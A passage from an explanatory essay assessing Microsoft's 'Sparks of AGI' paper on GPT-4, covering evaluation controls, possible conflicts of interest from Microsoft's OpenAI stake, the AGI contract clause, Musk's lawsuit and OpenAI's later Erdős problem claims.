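Bubeck's team had already followed some of Mitchell's recommendations in 2023, since it altered the unicorn drawing and reported failures. It did much less about controls, which Mitchell considers perhaps the most important recommendation and says AI researchers mostly neglect. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst used controls to explain how the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. The horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when it could not see the questioner's face.

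A more recent example from Mitchell's lecture shows how long such work can take. In 2007, researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years later, a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies chose the two puppets about equally often. The first team's lead author responded with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. The original study had controls and involved nothing improper, but it took other researchers to think of the bounce.

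Mitchell's group has applied the advice on mechanisms. It gave people and AI models puzzles that involved finding the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another, and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the result. When they drew the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. Scoring only the grids would have hidden this difference. In one case, OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

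*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes repetition and variation in its scoring. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into sets of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated runs, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. The leading models are far more reliable than the invented unicorn artist, but their scores still depend on the scoring method. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

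These scores probably exaggerate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Their approach to contamination is more relevant to Microsoft's paper. They wrote those starting questions themselves, chose tasks whose answers can be graded objectively, and released only about a fifth of the prompts. Bubeck's team had treated contamination as a reason not to use fixed tasks and scoring. For tasks with a right answer, the team could have used both by writing new questions.

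## Did Microsoft's stake in OpenAI compromise the paper?

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was a good reason to scrutinise "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", but nobody has shown that it changed what the researchers reported. Critics have charged that the paper was promotion presented as research, that a financial interest biased its conclusions, and that only interested parties could use the model. The claim of bias has the least evidence.

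### What Microsoft stood to gain

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and the next year it signed an agreement for exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2024). By May 2023 it had invested $13 billion, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times. Microsoft may not yet have paid all of that sum. In *Complaint*, the filing that began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk (2024) alleged that by November 2023 Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a $10 billion commitment.

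Microsoft was also building products on GPT-4, starting with Bing. If people believed the model was close to human intelligence, Microsoft could gain users and its investment in OpenAI could become more valuable.

The authors had professional interests as well. Microsoft reorganised parts of its research labs to include several groups to explore the idea of AGI, and put Bubeck in charge of one. But university researchers also build careers on exciting claims, so this kind of interest isn't unique to companies.

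### Was the paper a press release?

Sap told the New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He cited as evidence the authors' admission that their approach was informal. Marcus also objected to the format, because graphs, tables and abstracts suggest that other scientists have vetted the ideas. He called Bubeck's Twitter announcement of the paper "even more self-promotional" than the paper itself. The announcement is weak evidence, since AI researchers routinely advertise their papers on Twitter.

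The title is better evidence that Microsoft's stake compromised the paper. Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had not known what to call GPT-4's behaviour and picked "Sparks of AGI" as a phrase likely to excite fellow researchers. So they chose the paper's most contested words at least partly for their effect. In their defence, they were trying to excite other scientists. But Lee ran Microsoft Research, so a senior Microsoft manager helped pick the title.

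In Wired, Ringer said that the paper shows interesting phenomena and then makes over-the-top claims. That description fits the evidence better than "press release" does. The paper reports that GPT-4 fails at Sudoku and gets simple sums wrong, which companies don't usually announce about a partner's product. Even Marcus noted that the paper acknowledges GPT-4's trouble with planning complex tasks.

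The team also corrected the paper when critics found a fault. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) recall telling Bubeck what was in the 1994 statement on intelligence that the paper had used for its definition. Bubeck and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna credit Bubeck for this but complain that the revised paper defines general intelligence without reference to psychology or neuroscience. The correction left the central term with even less support, and the team kept the title.

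Hanna and Bender had made a much broader charge in February 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that too many AI publications come from company labs, or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding, and that many of these are "junk science". By this they meant work that outsiders cannot reproduce, is shielded by trade secrecy, is full of hype, and uses tests that do not measure what they are supposed to. Microsoft's paper was their first example. They worried mainly that people who fear AI will destroy humanity cite such papers to politicians, who then neglect existing harms such as wrongful arrests and housing discrimination.

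Much of the description fits, since outsiders could not reproduce the results and the paper did not establish that its tests measured intelligence. But Hanna and Bender gave no instance in which the paper had influenced a law or a regulator. They also stated as fact that language models cannot reason. If OpenAI's secrecy prevents scientists from confirming that GPT-4 reasons, it also makes the opposite harder to prove.

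### Did the money bias the conclusions?

A financial interest can affect research without anyone lying. Researchers who hope for a good result may stop testing once they have one, choose tasks that suit the model, or describe a rough drawing as beautiful. No critic has produced direct evidence of such bias, such as failures that the team left out, a message from a manager asking for stronger claims, or much lower ratings of the same outputs from a panel of independent judges.

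The published accounts are also consistent with honest enthusiasm, which can lead people to overrate a system whether or not their employer has invested in it. Lee told the New York Times that he began as a sceptic and then felt frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear". Bubeck has continued to defend the paper's approach since leaving Microsoft, but this is poor evidence of independence because he left for OpenAI.

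The reported failures count somewhat in the team's favour, because they make it less likely that the researchers hid everything unflattering. However, "Sparks" called GPT-4 an "incomplete" AGI, so the researchers could admit its failures in planning or arithmetic without giving up their main conclusion.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI still matters, though it doesn't show that the paper's findings are wrong. Drug companies also test their own drugs, and regulators guard against bias by asking for a plan written before the trial and the full data afterwards. Bubeck's team published neither a plan nor a full record of its sessions, so readers who worried about bias could not rule it out.

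### Who could use the model?

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave readers a reason to doubt the paper, and also gave the team early access to GPT-4 through Microsoft's work on Bing. Rival laboratories can normally check for a suspected bias by repeating the work, but they could not do so here, so the stake mattered more than it would have for a paper on a public model.

The claim that only interested parties had early access is slightly exaggerated, since the Alignment Research Center and Nathan Labenz had it too. But OpenAI chose these testers and had them look for dangers, not general intelligence.

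### The AGI clause

Microsoft also had a reason not to exaggerate. For years, its agreement with OpenAI contained a clause under which it would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause through OpenAI's public statements and press reports. The table combines that history with Musk's description of the 2020 licence.

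| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI plans to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 but no rights to AGI; OpenAI's non-profit board decides when AGI has arrived |
| 2023 | AGI now means systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total |
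| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technological progress |

The 2023 definition was secret until The Information, a technology news site, reported it in December 2024. It had little in common with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

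By October 2025 Microsoft had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and, if made before the end of 2030, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. On 27 April 2026 the companies made the licence non-exclusive and made OpenAI's payments independent of its technological progress. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge agreed.

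In principle, the clause gave Microsoft a reason not to call GPT-4 an AGI. If OpenAI's board had declared in March 2023 that GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft could have lost its rights to a model it had just built into its search engine. On this view, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" argued against Microsoft's interest, which would make the paper more believable.

But the paper put Microsoft's licence at very little risk. Microsoft's researchers had no say in whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and they called GPT-4 only an early and incomplete version of it. Microsoft could therefore benefit from the publicity around the word "AGI" and keep its licence. There is no evidence that the researchers chose their wording for this reason, or that they knew the licence's terms. Published reports don't establish whether the $100 billion definition of AGI already applied that March, but if it did, no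 test result in the paper could have triggered the clause. The clause weakens the argument that Microsoft's financial interests all favoured a bigger claim, but it is not evidence that the claim was right.

### Musk's lawsuit

The paper caused Microsoft and OpenAI some trouble. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early funding, sued the company and two of its leaders in a California court on 29 February 2024. He argued that they had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. He also alleged that GPT-4 was already an AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it.

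Musk relied heavily on Microsoft's own researchers, quoting their conclusion that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed" as an early, incomplete AGI and several of their comparisons between GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT. He also cited GPT-4's marks in exams for lawyers, graduate students and sommeliers. He concluded from this evidence that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI", which is more than the paper claims. The paper also used a different definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and nobody had shown that GPT-4 could do that.

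Musk predicted that OpenAI's board would never admit to having AGI, because Microsoft had so much to lose. He wrote that OpenAI's AGI would "always be a day away". In *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler thought this was not the worst argument, since OpenAI and Microsoft had a conflict of interest. But Siegler added that Musk, who had founded the competitor xAI in 2023, had one too. Siegler also expected Microsoft and OpenAI to respond that the paper was flawed, which would have put Microsoft in agreement with Sap and Marcus.

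No court decided whether GPT-4 was an AGI. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a judge was due to consider dismissing it, and filed a new one in federal court a few months later. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) treats the two suits as one continuing dispute. After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

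By then the case concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors did not get past the first question on their form, which was about timing. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Even if he wins, the question of Microsoft's licence has lost most of its practical importance, because the AGI clause appears to have ended three weeks before the verdict.

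### Does the pursuit of AGI encourage bad science?

Some critics think that the idea of AGI does more damage than any single investment. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal is so vague that it makes existing weaknesses in AI research worse. Ringer is one of the 16 authors. They describe three problems:

- If researchers do not define what they are looking for, nobody can refute their claims, and a measurement may not correspond to anything in the real world.
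- Researchers confuse science with engineering. They present a system that works as an achievement, without saying which hypothesis they tested or what result would have counted against it.
- They confuse exploratory research, which looks for new ideas in unfamiliar territory, with confirmatory research, which tests an idea stated in advance.

The last problem describes well what went wrong in Microsoft's paper. The team called its work "early experiments" in the subtitle, and trying out a strange new system for several months is a sensible way to explore it. But the team drew a conclusion about general intelligence, which needed a test planned in advance. It could have ended with hypotheses for others to test instead.

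Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that incentives can make researchers adopt goals with little scientific merit. They give OpenAI's charter as an example, because it defines AGI by the economic value of work. The secret contract went further, because its definition would have let OpenAI reach AGI through a very profitable product with narrow abilities.

They wrote a position paper and did not compare papers about AGI with other AI papers to see which are worse. Much of what they criticise, such as chasing the top score on a popular benchmark, also happens in work that never mentions AGI. But their account explains how a team could make Microsoft's mistakes without any investment in OpenAI.

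### Claims that outsiders can check

Two later claims from OpenAI show that a company's interest matters much less when outsiders can check the result. Both are about problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bubeck, who was by then at OpenAI, had also promoted the result. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. He listed a problem as open if he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers. Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts. Bubeck apologised and confirmed that the model had found only existing solutions, though he still thought this valuable because searching the mathematical literature is hard.

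OpenAI had at least as much reason to exaggerate as Microsoft had in 2023, and this time its staff did make a false claim. The claim did not last, because the list of problems and the old papers were public. Bloom could check it without access to GPT-5, its training data or its settings, and without speculating about anyone's motives.

The second claim held up. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and Erdős found grids that do somewhat better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the count stays below n to the power 1 + ε once n is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that reach or exceed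 this limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

OpenAI had a large financial interest. That same month, AP put the company's value at $852 billion and reported that it was moving towards what could be one of the largest stock-market launches in history. This interest did not matter to the mathematicians, because the proof contained every step they needed to check it. They did not need to know how many times the model had failed or what was in its training data.

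A correct proof does not show outsiders how much help the model had, how often it succeeds, or how well it does outside mathematics, and claims about the model still depend on those facts. Whoever owns a share of OpenAI, any reader can check the rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, which impressed Bubeck in 2022. But mathematicians have known this result for more than 2,000 years, so the proof's validity does not show whether GPT-4 worked it out or put a familiar argument into verse.
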